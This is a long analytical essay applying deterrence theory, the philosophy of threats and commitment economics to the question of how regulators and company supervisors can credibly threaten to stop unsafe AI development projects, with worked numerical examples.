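Many scholars of international politics doubt that a record of standing firm does much to make later threats credible. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press argues that leaders judge a threat by the other side's power and interests in the current crisis, and pay little attention to whether it kept its word in the past. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, whose work Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo criticise, likewise found that the success of American threats since the Second World War did not depend on whether the United States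 had carried out earlier ones.

Applied to AI, this objection implies that a developer should work out what the overseer would lose by stopping a project today and how much harm the stop would prevent, and ignore the overseer's history. The objection is partly convincing, because both the loss and the harm prevented can change a great deal from one model to the next.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that a country's past is one of the main things others use to judge its present resolve. Leaders may therefore rely on it without mentioning it in the discussions that sceptics have examined. In 2003 Saddam Hussein doubted that the United States would accept heavy casualties, partly because it had left Lebanon after marines were killed there in 1983. A developer similarly can't directly observe how much a regulator fears public anger, and may have little to go on except what the regulator did last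 time.

They also argue that crises are the wrong place to look for the effects of reputation, because a strong reputation prevents many challenges that would otherwise have become crises. Once a crisis begins, both sides get new information from troop movements and diplomacy, so the past matters less. Anyone who studied only developers that had openly defied an overseer would make the same mistake, because they would leave out the developers that earlier stops had deterred.

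Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo looked instead at whether new disputes arose, and found that countries that had given in were twice as likely to face another challenge as those that had stood firm or fought. The effect was particularly strong for the opponent they had given in to, but other countries became bolder too. Weakness rather than reputation may explain some of this, since a weak country has more reason to give in and is also a more tempting target.

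Evidence from within countries applies more closely to an AI regulator. Tingley and Walter cite Walter's earlier finding that governments with a reputation for toughness could deter later separatists. A government that faces several separatist movements resembles a regulator that faces several AI companies, because each movement or company can see how the others are treated.

Even an effective reputation may not be worth the losses needed to build or protect it. A 1965 US Defense Department memo attributed 70 percent of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting the country's reputation. Schelling thought the 30,000 American deaths in Korea were "undoubtedly worth it" for their effect on Soviet expectations. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think such losses were easier to justify when further confrontations with the Soviet Union were certain, and call them exorbitant for a country without a comparable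 adversary. An overseer should likewise consider how many projects it still expects to face. If the stopping cost in the running example were 200 instead of 60, a stop would leave the overseer 160 worse off than allowing the violation, and it would have to deter more than four later violations to come out ahead.

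## Whether it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed

An overseer that stops a project to protect its reputation expects to benefit later. Suppose instead that this is the last project. The overseer threatened to stop it if the developer proceeded unsafely, and the developer has done so. In the running example, the overseer now loses 70 by stopping the project and 50 by allowing it. Backward induction predicts that the overseer will allow the project, but some philosophers have argued that it should carry out the threat. Much of the debate concerned nuclear deterrence, because a country that retaliates after an all-out attack may have nothing left to protect.

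### The paradox of deterrence

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The intention to retaliate is probably necessary to prevent the attack, and very likely to succeed.
2. The attack would be a terrible injustice, and retaliation would do about as much harm or less.
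3. When this much harm is at stake, one ought to do whatever has the best expected consequences, provided the risk of doing something evil is small.
4. The country therefore ought to form the intention to retaliate.
5. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people.
6. It can therefore be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

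This conflicts with the common belief that it is wrong to intend something you know to be wrong. For example, a man who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult is hardly a better person if the insult never comes. Kavka replies that an intention usually matters only because of the act it leads to. A deterrent intention also influences the other side, and if it works, nobody performs the act. Someone who thinks evil intentions are always wrong can still reject step 3, but Kavka finds that view too one-sided.

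It follows that a rational and good leader can't intend to retaliate, because such a leader knows there would be conclusive reasons not to. To protect the country, the leader might therefore have to become a worse person, who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives, or else give control to a machine or to people who already want revenge.

One could also question step 5. Finkelstein (1999) argues in *Threats and Preemptive Practices* that a harm that was forbidden at first may sometimes become permissible once the threat has failed to deter the wrongdoing. This seems plausible for a developer that ignored a fair warning, but less so for the hospitals that depend on the developer's system, since they did not ignore any warning.

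*Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (Lewis 1984) separates the moral paradox of nuclear deterrence from a paradox about rationality, in which forming an intention serves your ends but carrying it out would not. The moral paradox seldom applies to an overseer of AI, because few stops would do harm on the scale of a nuclear war. But an overseer can easily face the paradox about rationality when stopping is very costly to it.

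### The toxin puzzle

A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by morning, and you may then change your mind. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, argues that you would find it very hard to win the money:

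1. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that.
2. You will therefore have no reason to drink and a good reason not to.
3. You know this tonight.
4. You can't intend to do something if you know you will have no reason to do it and a good reason not to.
5. You therefore can't form the intention, although it would be worth a million dollars.

Planning to change your mind after midnight doesn't help, because then you don't intend to drink. Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, any more than they can believe whatever they like.

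An overseer making a threat has a similar problem, although developers have no brain scanner. Wapner (2024) studies a version of the puzzle in which detection is imperfect, and puts the accuracy of current lie detection at 70 to 80 percent. Suppose the developer in the running example can tell a sincere threat from a bluff 75 percent of the time, and initially thinks the two equally likely. If the threat seems sincere, the developer puts the chance of a stop at 75 percent and complies. If it seems like a bluff, the developer puts the chance at 25 percent, below the 30 percent needed to deter it, and proceeds.

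| What the overseer plans | Its expected loss |
|---|---|
| Bluff | 40 |
| Intend to stop, and do so if the developer proceeds | 25 |
| Intend to stop, but relent if the developer proceeds | 20 |

The last plan would be the best, but if Kavka is right, nobody can adopt it. An overseer that plans to relent is bluffing, and so expects to lose 40. Philosophers dispute whether a rational overseer can adopt the plan with an expected loss of 25, since that plan requires it to choose a loss of 70 over a loss of 50 if the threat fails.

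In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the billionaire forbids arrangements such as hiring a killer to shoot you if you don't drink the toxin. An overseer has no such restriction and can use laws or contracts to give itself a reason to carry out its threat.

### Gauthier's defence of carrying out threats

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that the plan that loses 25 is rational, and so is each step of it. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the argument, which in outline is:

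1. It is rational to form whatever intention best serves your aims.
2. If only a sincere threat will deter, intending to retaliate best serves your aims.
3. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational.
4. Retaliating must therefore be rational if the threat fails.

But the argument also works in reverse. If retaliating is irrational because it only does further harm, step 3 implies that intending to retaliate is irrational too. MacIntosh discusses a similar objection by Mark Vorobej. If we judge people's dispositions rather than their individual acts, the best disposition before an attack is to retaliate, but the best one afterwards is not to, so a rational person would switch. Gauthier could correctly answer that a disposition people abandon so easily would never deter anyone, but this shows only that an unshakeable disposition would be useful, not that acting on it would be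 rational.

Lewis denies that an act must be rational because it was rational to intend it. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so the first can be right and the second wrong. Lewis finds it sad that the right act may cause the wrong one. On this view, an overseer could rationally make itself the sort of agency that stops unsafe projects whatever the consequences, and then be wrong to stop one.

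Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, defends the standard view that an act's rationality depends on its own expected consequences. Parfit agrees that it can be rational to make yourself irrational. Suppose a robber threatens to kill your children unless you open your safe. You take a drug that makes you temporarily mad, and the robber sees that threatening you is pointless. Taking the drug was rational, but while you are mad, you burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them. If acts were rational whenever they came from a useful disposition, burning the manuscripts would be rational too, which Parfit finds hard to believe.

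### Gauthier's change of mind

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew much of his earlier defence. In the later theory, it is rational to keep a commitment only if keeping it leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because a millionaire who is ill for a day is better off than someone who never tried for the money. Carrying out an isolated threat fails the test, because the overseer loses 70 if it stops the project and would have lost only 50 if it had made no threat. The overseer also learns from the threat's failure that making it was a mistake, however sensible it seemed at the time.

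Promises do better than threats on this test. If the developer complies because the overseer promised to let a compliant project run, the overseer loses 10 instead of 50. Keeping the promise is then rational, even if the overseer would later gain a little by breaking it.

Gauthier makes an exception for threats that belong to a wider policy. For example, a firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. A single act of retaliation may lose the firm money, even counting the effect on its reputation, but the act is rational if the firm is still better off than it would have been without the policy.

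Suppose the overseer has a policy of stopping every unsafe project, and the policy has already prevented one violation, which saved the overseer 40. The developer of the last project then goes ahead with an unsafe project. Stopping it would cost the overseer 20 more than allowing it, so the policy would still leave the overseer 20 better off. On Gauthier's later theory, the overseer should stop the project.

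This argument differs from the one about reputation, which counted only violations that a stop would still prevent. Here the benefit is in the past, and the overseer keeps it even if it relents. Parfit objects that past benefits are not a good reason to accept a further loss. In his example, you are on a desert island with someone who regularly threatens to set off a bomb, and you have made yourself ignore all threats. This once saved your life. Now a rescue party has just landed, and the other person threatens to blow you both up unless you hand over a coconut. It would be absurd to refuse and die because refusing had been useful before.

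Even Gauthier's later theory rules out what he calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the whole policy could gain. If the stopping cost were 500, stopping the project would leave the overseer 460 worse off than allowing it. The policy would have to prevent at least twelve violations to make up for that.

### Resolute choice

*Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (McClennen 1990) compares ways of planning when your preferences will change. A sophisticated chooser considers only plans it predicts it will still want to carry out later. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it. In the example, a sophisticated overseer knows that it would relent, so it can only bluff and lose 40, while a resolute overseer expects to lose 25.

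Critics answer that people can make resolutions but can't carry them out once their preferences have changed. If so, the plan that loses 25 was never available, and the sophisticated overseer didn't pass up a better option. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) observes that the standard theory treats rules only as maxims, which leaves people with a second-best outcome when they could all gain from treating rules as real constraints.

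An overseer that has resolved to stop a project still needs a reason to do so when the time comes. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen's answer is that the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolution when doing so is best for both. This is easy to see with a safety rule that protects an agency year after year, but harder to see with a single failed threat, where the later self just loses another 20. So for a single threat, only Gauthier's 1984 argument clearly supports a stop. For the last project under a successful policy, Gauthier's later theory also supports a stop, and McClennen's probably does, while Lewis and Parfit would still have the overseer allow the project.

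Lewis doubts that real decisions are often this clear. After a nuclear attack, a president wouldn't know how much of the country was left or whether a counterattack might save it. Retaliating could therefore be right, and intending to retaliate only if it was right would deter an enemy well enough. An overseer is also unsure of its estimates. It might put the risk at 5 percent beforehand and at 8 percent after seeing what the developer did, which would make a stop worthwhile. But Lewis was writing about weapons so terrible that even a threat that might not be carried out would frighten people. The developer in the example complies only if the chance of a stop is above 30 percent, so being unsure whether the overseer would act may not be enough to deter it.

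MacIntosh suggests changing what one wants. If an overseer's desire to punish became strong enough, stopping the project would be rational in the ordinary sense. People can't easily choose their desires, but many already want to punish unfairness.

### What people do when a threat has failed

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so rejecting one is like carrying out a failed threat.

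Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An Experimental Analysis of Ultimatum Bargaining*, had 21 pairs of students divide sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered a little over a third of the money on average, and responders rejected about one offer in ten. When the students played again a week later, proposers offered slightly less and responders rejected roughly a quarter of the offers. In many later experiments, responders rejected about half of all offers below 20 percent of the sum.

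Higher stakes make people less willing to reject a given share. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1996) found little difference between dividing $10 and $100. But Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, raised the sum from 20 to 20,000 rupees in villages in India, where the largest sum was worth months of wages, and rejections fell almost to zero. An overseer facing a very large loss may therefore relent however unfairly the developer has behaved. However, an official who orders a stop personally bears little of the loss, so the decision may feel more like one about $10.

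Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, studied punishment in groups of four. Each of 240 students received 20 units per round and could invest them in a group project. Every unit invested returned 0.4 to each member, so investing helped the group but cost the investor money. In some rounds, members could then pay one unit to take three from another member. The groups changed every round, so nobody met the same person twice or gained from punishing. Even so, 84 percent punished at least once in six rounds, and 34 percent did so more than five times. They mostly punished people who had invested less than average, and members invested more when punishment was possible.

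In the running example, the overseer gives up 20 to make the developer lose 100, a better rate than the students had. But the students spent small sums and harmed only the person they were angry with, while stopping an AI project also hurts its users.

### Anger as a commitment

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can make threats credible. Suppose someone wants to steal your $200 briefcase, and taking the thief to court would cost you $300 in lost earnings. A thief who thinks you are coolly rational will steal it, but one who knows you would be furious enough to go to court whatever it cost will leave it alone. The anger makes you act against your interests once the briefcase is gone, but it also makes the theft less likely.

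Anger makes an overseer's threat credible only if other people can recognise the anger in advance and can usually tell it from pretence. Frank thought that facial expressions and a person's reputation help with this. An angry overseer might also stop a project over an honest mistake, or keep it stopped after the developer has fixed the problem, which would weaken the developer's reason to comply.

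### Agencies and boards

Groups seem less inclined than individuals to punish at a loss. When Bornstein and Yaniv (1998) had groups of three play the ultimatum game against each other, the groups offered less than individuals did and were willing to accept less. Delay also makes punishment less likely. In *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), Grimm and Mengel found that responders accepted fewer than 20 percent of low offers when they answered at once, but more than half when they had to wait about ten minutes. A regulator's hearings last far longer than that. But these were students playing for money, and a real agency might become angrier if the developer misled it during the hearings.

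An agency or board is also likely to bluff badly. Kavka gives a group that decides collectively as an example of a defender whose bluff the other side would probably detect. If a board privately agrees to relent, several directors and their staff will know, and one of them may tell the developer.

Organisations have an advantage in following policies. An agency can instruct its staff to apply a rule, and they may apply it because it is their job, without needing to be angry or to work out whether this particular stop is worthwhile. Their superiors can still overrule them, and are most likely to do so when the stop would be expensive.

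## Binding the overseer in advance

Developers have reason to doubt an agency's rule for stopping projects if the agency's superiors can set it aside whenever a stop becomes expensive. An overseer can reduce that doubt with a commitment device, an advance arrangement that either removes the option of backing down, such as an automatic shutdown, or penalizes it, such as a contract that makes the overseer pay for ignoring a violation. A law can give officials the power to stop a project, as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would in the United States, without preventing or penalizing a failure to use it.

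### What binding is worth

In the running example, an unbound overseer loses 50, because the developer proceeds and the overseer lets it. A bound overseer loses 10 if the developer yields and 70 if it doesn't. If the developer yields with probability y, the bound overseer expects to lose 10y + 70(1 − y), or 70 − 60y. This is less than 50 when y is above one third.

If a developer knew the overseer would stop it, it would yield, since it would lose 70 by proceeding. But the overseer can't be sure that the developer understands the commitment, believes it, or is able to comply. A developer close to bankruptcy might proceed regardless of the commitment.

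Commitment devices also fail. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a policymaker who makes a plan, is tempted to abandon it, and gives in with a fixed probability that the public knows. In the running example, the developer yields if the chance of a stop is above 30 percent, so a device that held only 35 percent of the time would be enough. If the device held 25 percent of the time, the developer would proceed, and the overseer would lose 70 a quarter of the time and 50 otherwise. The average loss would be 55, which is worse than the 50 it would lose with no device.

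A device may also stop a project that complied. The overseer then loses 62 instead of 10, because it bears the stopping cost of 60 plus 2 for the fifth of the expected harm that remains. If this happens to a share f of compliant projects, binding is worthwhile only when y is above 20 / (60 − 52f).

| Share of compliant projects stopped by mistake | Binding pays if the developer yields with a probability above |
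|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 25% | 43% |
| 50% | 59% |

False alarms also make the developer less likely to comply. If it loses 100 from a stop whether or not it complied, it complies only when a violation raises the chance of a stop by more than 30 percentage points. A device that halts half of all violating projects therefore no longer deters the developer once it also halts 20 percent of compliant ones.

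### Rules against discretion

The economic case for binding policymakers comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977). Discretion here means choosing, at each moment, whatever is best given the current situation. Kydland and Prescott showed that this can produce worse results than a fixed rule, even when policymakers want what the public wants and know exactly what their actions will do. People base their decisions today on what they expect policymakers to do later. When the time comes to act, a policymaker with discretion takes those decisions as given and ignores how expectations of its policy shaped them.

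"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, the government's best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People expect this, so they build, and the government has to pay for the protection. A law against building there would have prevented the houses and made the dams and levees unnecessary. A developer reasons the same way if it releases an unsafe system because hospitals will soon depend on it and the overseer will then be unwilling to stop it.

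Their best-known example is inflation, of which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) gives a simple version. Unemployment u falls below its normal rate u* only if inflation π is higher than people expected:

u = u* − α(π − expected π).

The policymaker dislikes inflation, with a weight of γ, but would also like unemployment to be only ku*, where k is less than 1. Once people have agreed on their wages, a little surprise inflation would create jobs, so the policymaker causes some. People expect this when they set their wages. Nobody is surprised, unemployment stays at u*, and inflation settles at

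π = α(1 − k)u* / γ.

If normal unemployment is 5 percent, the policymaker's target is 4 percent, α is 1 and γ is 0.5, inflation is 2 percent and unemployment stays at 5 percent. A policymaker bound to zero inflation would have had the same unemployment.

Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules because everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one. They also suggested that new rules take effect only two years after Congress passes them. A similar delay would prevent a government from repealing an AI safety rule to save one project, unless the project could wait two years.

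A rule can still respond to circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that prescribe the same action in every case from rules that prescribe different actions for different cases. "Stop any project that skips a required test" is the first kind. Adding "but give hospitals 30 days to switch" makes it the second kind, and the developer can still predict what will happen.

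### Automatic triggers

A trigger fixes the condition for a stop in advance, so that nobody has to make the decision when it is hardest. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices move past a preset level. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rules only move discretion elsewhere, because somebody still has to define the trigger, measure it and verify the result. An overseer that wants to avoid a stop can do so without breaking the rule, by ordering a second test or calling the first result provisional.

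Their own proposed trigger uses two published numbers: the time a company took to build a model and the time an independent team took to check it. The company also states beforehand which checks it must finish before its next major step. The numbers serve only as a warning that checking is falling behind, but unfinished checks require the company to pause. A company could cheat by measuring the build time from a late start or defining the checks narrowly, so they want an outside supervisor to measure both times.

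*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from bank regulation, where riskier assets require more capital. Each model would receive a score equal to its training compute multiplied by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach. A model with half the autonomy and half the reach of the leading systems would score a quarter of its compute. Higher scores would bring tighter isolation, more audits and slower deployment. Developers can aim to finish just below a fixed threshold, so Mehta would let the requirements move with the industry's rate of progress. The regulator would have to respond publicly to a published index of that progress but could still decide not to tighten the rules, an arrangement Mehta calls "guided discretion". It would therefore constrain the regulator only to the extent that the regulator wants to avoid explaining its decisions publicly.

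A trigger responds to a measurement, which may be wrong. One faulty test could halt every project that relies on it at the same time. Smaller automatic responses, such as extra audits, make such mistakes less harmful but also deter developers less.

### Permission that lapses unless renewed

Under an ordinary licence, a project continues unless the overseer acts to stop it. If the permission expires on a fixed date, the overseer has to renew it to keep the project running, so delay and disagreement lead to a stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose this for AI agents, with a named owner and an expiry date for each.

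An expiry date doesn't change what the overseer loses. In the running example, the overseer still loses 70 by letting an unsafe project's permission lapse and 50 by renewing it, so if it considers the matter, it renews. The date helps more if someone has to sign the renewal and answer for it. Suppose signing for a project known to be unsafe exposes the overseer to lawsuits that would lose it another 25. It would then lose 75 by renewing, so it would let the permission lapse. It would still renew a compliant project's permission, because signing for one doesn't carry that risk.

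Customers also have a reason to prepare. A hospital that knows a system's permission may end in December is more likely to keep an alternative ready, which makes stopping the system less disruptive.

Overseers can undermine expiring approvals by granting repeated short extensions until renewal becomes a formality. A developer might also wait until just after a renewal to break the rules, so the overseer needs a way to act between renewals. An understaffed agency may let approvals for safe projects lapse. If it missed 5 percent of renewals, it would lose an extra 2.6 per compliant project on average.

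Expiry dates on an overseer's own powers can weaken it. Mehta suggests that the regulator's authority should end unless the legislature renews it, which protects companies from a regulator that abuses its position. But a developer that expects the power to end in six months may stall instead of complying.

### Delegating the decision

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about stable inflation than society does. In the inflation formula, raising γ from 0.5 to 1 lowers inflation from 2 to 1 percent and leaves unemployment at 5 percent. But Rogoff found that the ideal banker's weight on inflation is large but finite, because a banker who cared about nothing else would do too little for employment after a large shock, such as a sudden rise in oil prices.

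A government can similarly give the power to stop projects to a body that bears less of the cost of stopping. The threat to stop works when the body's own cost is between 8 and 40, or about 13 to 67 percent of the usual 60.

Rogoff's warning applies when the cost of stopping jumps. Suppose it rises to 250 because hospitals need the system during an epidemic. A body that bears half of this cost weighs 125 against the expected harm of 40 that a stop would prevent, so it allows the project. A body that bears 15 percent weighs only 37.5 against the same harm, so it stops the project, and society loses 260 instead of 50. Both bodies would have deterred the developer in normal times, so the government should choose the one that bears half.

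Governments can undo delegation by dismissing officials, cutting budgets or taking the decision back. It may be best to make this possible but politically damaging. If the government would lose 100 in political support by overruling the body, it would accept an ordinary stop, because overruling the body would save only 20. It would overrule the body in the epidemic, when doing so would save 210.

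Central banks provide some evidence that delegation works. New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom reformed their central banks in the 1990s, drawing on this research, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports studies linking independence to lower inflation without higher average unemployment. Countries whose voters most disliked inflation may also have been the readiest to make their central banks independent, so independence may explain only part of the lower inflation. Central banks change interest rates routinely, whereas halting a popular AI system would be rare and conspicuous, and politicians may find it harder not to interfere.

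### Pledges and money spent beforehand

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The ways of making such a promise believable also apply to threats. They draw on political scientist James Fearon's 1997 distinction between tying one's hands and sinking costs. A government that ties its hands suffers a loss only if it breaks its word, whereas one that sinks costs bears them whatever it does later.

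Public pledges bind a government through audience costs, the support or reputation it loses by going back on its word. In the running example, the overseer loses 20 more by stopping an unsafe project than by allowing it, so the audience cost must exceed 20 to make the threat to stop credible. If it is 25, the overseer would lose 75 by backing down, and the threat is credible. If it is 15, the overseer backs down anyway and loses 65, so it would have done better not to make the pledge. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) identifies the loss from reneging as a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments on exchange rates.

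A pledge that is strong enough today may be too weak later. If growing dependence doubles the stopping cost to 120, the overseer loses 130 by stopping, and the pledge works only if the overseer would lose more than 80 by breaking it. Patell and Guest describe a similar problem for countries, in which penalties that look large now may later look trivial next to what a country could gain with powerful AI. They add that intentions change as officials leave or change their minds. A new minister may lose little by breaking a predecessor's pledge.

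The audience for a pledge may not object when it is broken, either. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Likewise, people who use an AI system every day may be grateful when the government backs down from stopping it. Whoever made the pledge can also rewrite it before it becomes inconvenient. By Mehta's account, Anthropic did this in 2026 when it replaced its earlier commitments to pause with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

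Spending money beforehand does little to make the threat to stop credible. Suppose the overseer spends 25 on an inspection centre to show that it is serious. If the developer then proceeds unsafely, the 25 is gone either way, and stopping still loses the overseer 20 more than allowing the project. The spending helps only if it shows that the overseer is tough, with a stopping cost of 30. But being believed to be tough reduces a tough overseer's loss from 40 to 10, a gain of 30, and a soft overseer's loss from 50 to 10, a gain of 40. A soft overseer would therefore pay any sum that a tough one would, so the developer learns nothing from the inspection centre.

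Spending works better if it changes the overseer's later choice. If the overseer spends 15 on backup systems that cut its stopping cost to 35, it loses only 45 by stopping. The developer then complies, and the overseer loses 25 in total, including the 15 spent on backups. Mobilising troops in a crisis similarly costs money and puts the country in a better position to fight.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples include public commitments to test models, which tie hands, and testing facilities and licensing requirements, which are sunk costs. It adds two other kinds of cost. The sender keeps paying installment costs in future, such as the cost of accounting for the chips in data centres. Reducible costs come at the start but can be recovered over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can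 interpret. All of these may show good intentions, but most would do little to make a threatened stop more credible, because they neither penalise backing down nor make stopping less costly. Chip accounting, for instance, helps an overseer notice a forbidden training run but doesn't make the overseer more willing to halt it.

### Contracts, compensation funds and renegotiation

A contract that penalizes an overseer for backing down does not make its threat to stop a project credible if both parties to the contract would rather cancel it once the developer proceeds. Suppose the overseer agrees to pay an outside party 25 whenever it fails to stop a violation. Backing down would then lose the overseer 75 and stopping would lose it 70, so with the contract in force it would stop the project, and the outsider would receive nothing. But the overseer can instead offer the outsider 10 to cancel the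 contract and then back down, for a total loss of 60. Both are better off, so the outsider accepts. A developer that foresees this ignores the contract.

The overseer can do better by giving the claim to someone who wants the project stopped. Backing down saves the overseer only 20, so it can't buy out a holder who would lose more than that if the project continued. But the developer would gain 100 from continuing and might contribute too, so together they could offer up to 120. Such a deal is harder to arrange if the claim belongs to many people who must all agree to cancel it.

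Some renegotiation does no harm. If the developer offers to comply fully if the overseer lifts the stop, the overseer gets what it wanted. But if developers that comply late end up no worse off than those that comply early, every developer will try a violation first. The overseer needs some penalty that still applies after the developer complies, such as a minimum length for the stop.

A compensation fund avoids the renegotiation problem by lowering the overseer's cost of stopping. Suppose developers pay into a fund that compensates government agencies and other users when a stop interrupts a service. If the fund covers 30 of the overseer's cost of 60, then after a violation the overseer loses 40 by stopping the project and 50 by allowing it, so it has no wish to escape the arrangement. The fund has to cover more than 20 of the cost to make the threat credible, but less than 52, or the overseer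 would also stop compliant projects. A government could still ruin the scheme by spending the money on something else.

Contracts can also bind the developers that choose to sign them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models companies that race in pairs. A company that skips safety works s times as fast but may lose everything in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/s, the companies do better as a group by skipping safety. Above that, they would do better as a group with safety, but they keep skipping it until the chance reaches 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, this range runs from 33 to 78 percent.

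Punishing all unsafe work helps within that range of risk but suppresses useful innovation below it, and a regulator may not know which case it faces. In the model, companies that can pledge safety, and face punishment only for breaking the pledge, behave more safely within the range and still innovate freely below it. But the model counts only the companies' own gains and losses as welfare. Counting harm to outsiders would make safety worthwhile at lower risks, where companies have little reason to pledge it. The model also assumes that somebody will carry out the punishment.

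### Several people who can each stop a project

If one overseer is unlikely to act, a government can give the same power to several. Suppose each has an independent 15 percent chance of stopping a violation. Two overseers would have a combined chance of 28 percent, which isn't enough to deter the developer, but three would have a 39 percent chance, which is. False alarms add up in the same way, so three overseers who each stop 2 percent of compliant projects would together stop about 6 percent.

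The gain disappears if all three answer to the same minister or depend on the same system, since they will probably back down together. Holders may also wait for one another, as the riders on the Massachusetts escalator perhaps did. Suppose each would gain 2 from seeing the project stopped but lose 1 by being the person who stopped it. A sole holder would act. In the equilibrium where each holder acts with the same probability, the chance that nobody acts is 25 percent with two holders and 46 percent with ten.

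Launch controllers avoid this by asking every station in turn before a rocket takes off, so nobody can stay silent and hope that a colleague will speak. A single "no-go" holds the launch. At Toyota, any worker on the line can pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. An organisation could undermine either arrangement without abolishing it by appointing people who never object.

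### A supervisor with a stop authority

Rosenbacke and colleagues combine several of these devices in a proposal for an independent supervisor inside each leading AI company. The supervisor's team would have the same access as employees. All the companies would pay into a common fund for these teams, so that no company paid its own supervisor. The person with the stop power would not report to the chief executive and could block three kinds of action from a published list: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability, and letting AI agents operate outside an isolated test environment. Disagreements would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, and then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step.

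The proposal delegates the power to stop a project to a supervisor who bears little of the company's loss. The supervisor may also lose little by doing nothing, so the proposal has the supervisor's decisions not to act recorded and reviewed by others. To limit the damage from mistakes, it includes a fast appeal and a short emergency stop that only the outside body could extend.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also insist that somebody must have used the stop or tested it in front of independent observers, or else the company should say openly that neither has happened. A test can show that the mechanism works and that staff obey the order. It shows less about whether anyone would be willing to order a real stop, because everyone knows that a drill will soon end. Many real stops don't prove good supervision either, since earlier checks may be failing. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather know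 how many decisions changed after someone objected.

The supervisor's authority would initially rest on a contract, which the plan's proposers admit is weakest when a stop is most needed. A company facing a stop after years of work could withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the project abroad. The proposers therefore want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to insist on supervision until a law requires it. The binding stops would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed, so that none had to slow down alone. In October 2026, the proposers knew of no leading company that had said who outside the company could stop any of its work.

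### Promising both a risk ceiling and a deadline

Binding the overseer doesn't help if it has promised something impossible. A government might promise that the danger from AI development will stay below a ceiling, and also that safety measures won't delay development long enough for a rival country to take the lead. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a regulator can keep both promises. This depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

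As in Gan's model of three racing companies, unregulated development takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The ceiling limits the risk to a little under 5 percent a month, and the deadline allows each stage of development to arrive up to 12 months late, so a company has 30 months in all. Without any safety research, merely operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Even with all the company's computing power, this takes at least

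T = 4.05 / (0.236 × a)

months. Here 4.05 is the natural logarithm of the required reduction, 0.236 is the fastest possible monthly progress in the scenario, and a is the productivity of safety research relative to the scenario's assumption. If the assumption is right, a is 1 and T is 17.2 months. If a is below 0.57, T is more than 30 months, and no rule can keep both promises.

Meeting this condition isn't enough, because the company also needs computing power to develop the model. Gan shows that both promises are possible if a is at least 0.69. The company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent at a productivity of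 0.69. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have had over five years. It is not known whether any rule works when a is between 0.57 and 0.69.

If research proves only half as productive as assumed, keeping to the ceiling would delay development by 25 months. The government would then have to break one of its two promises, and with a rival close behind, developers would probably expect it to abandon the ceiling. It could be more credible if it made only one of the promises, or said in advance which one it would break.

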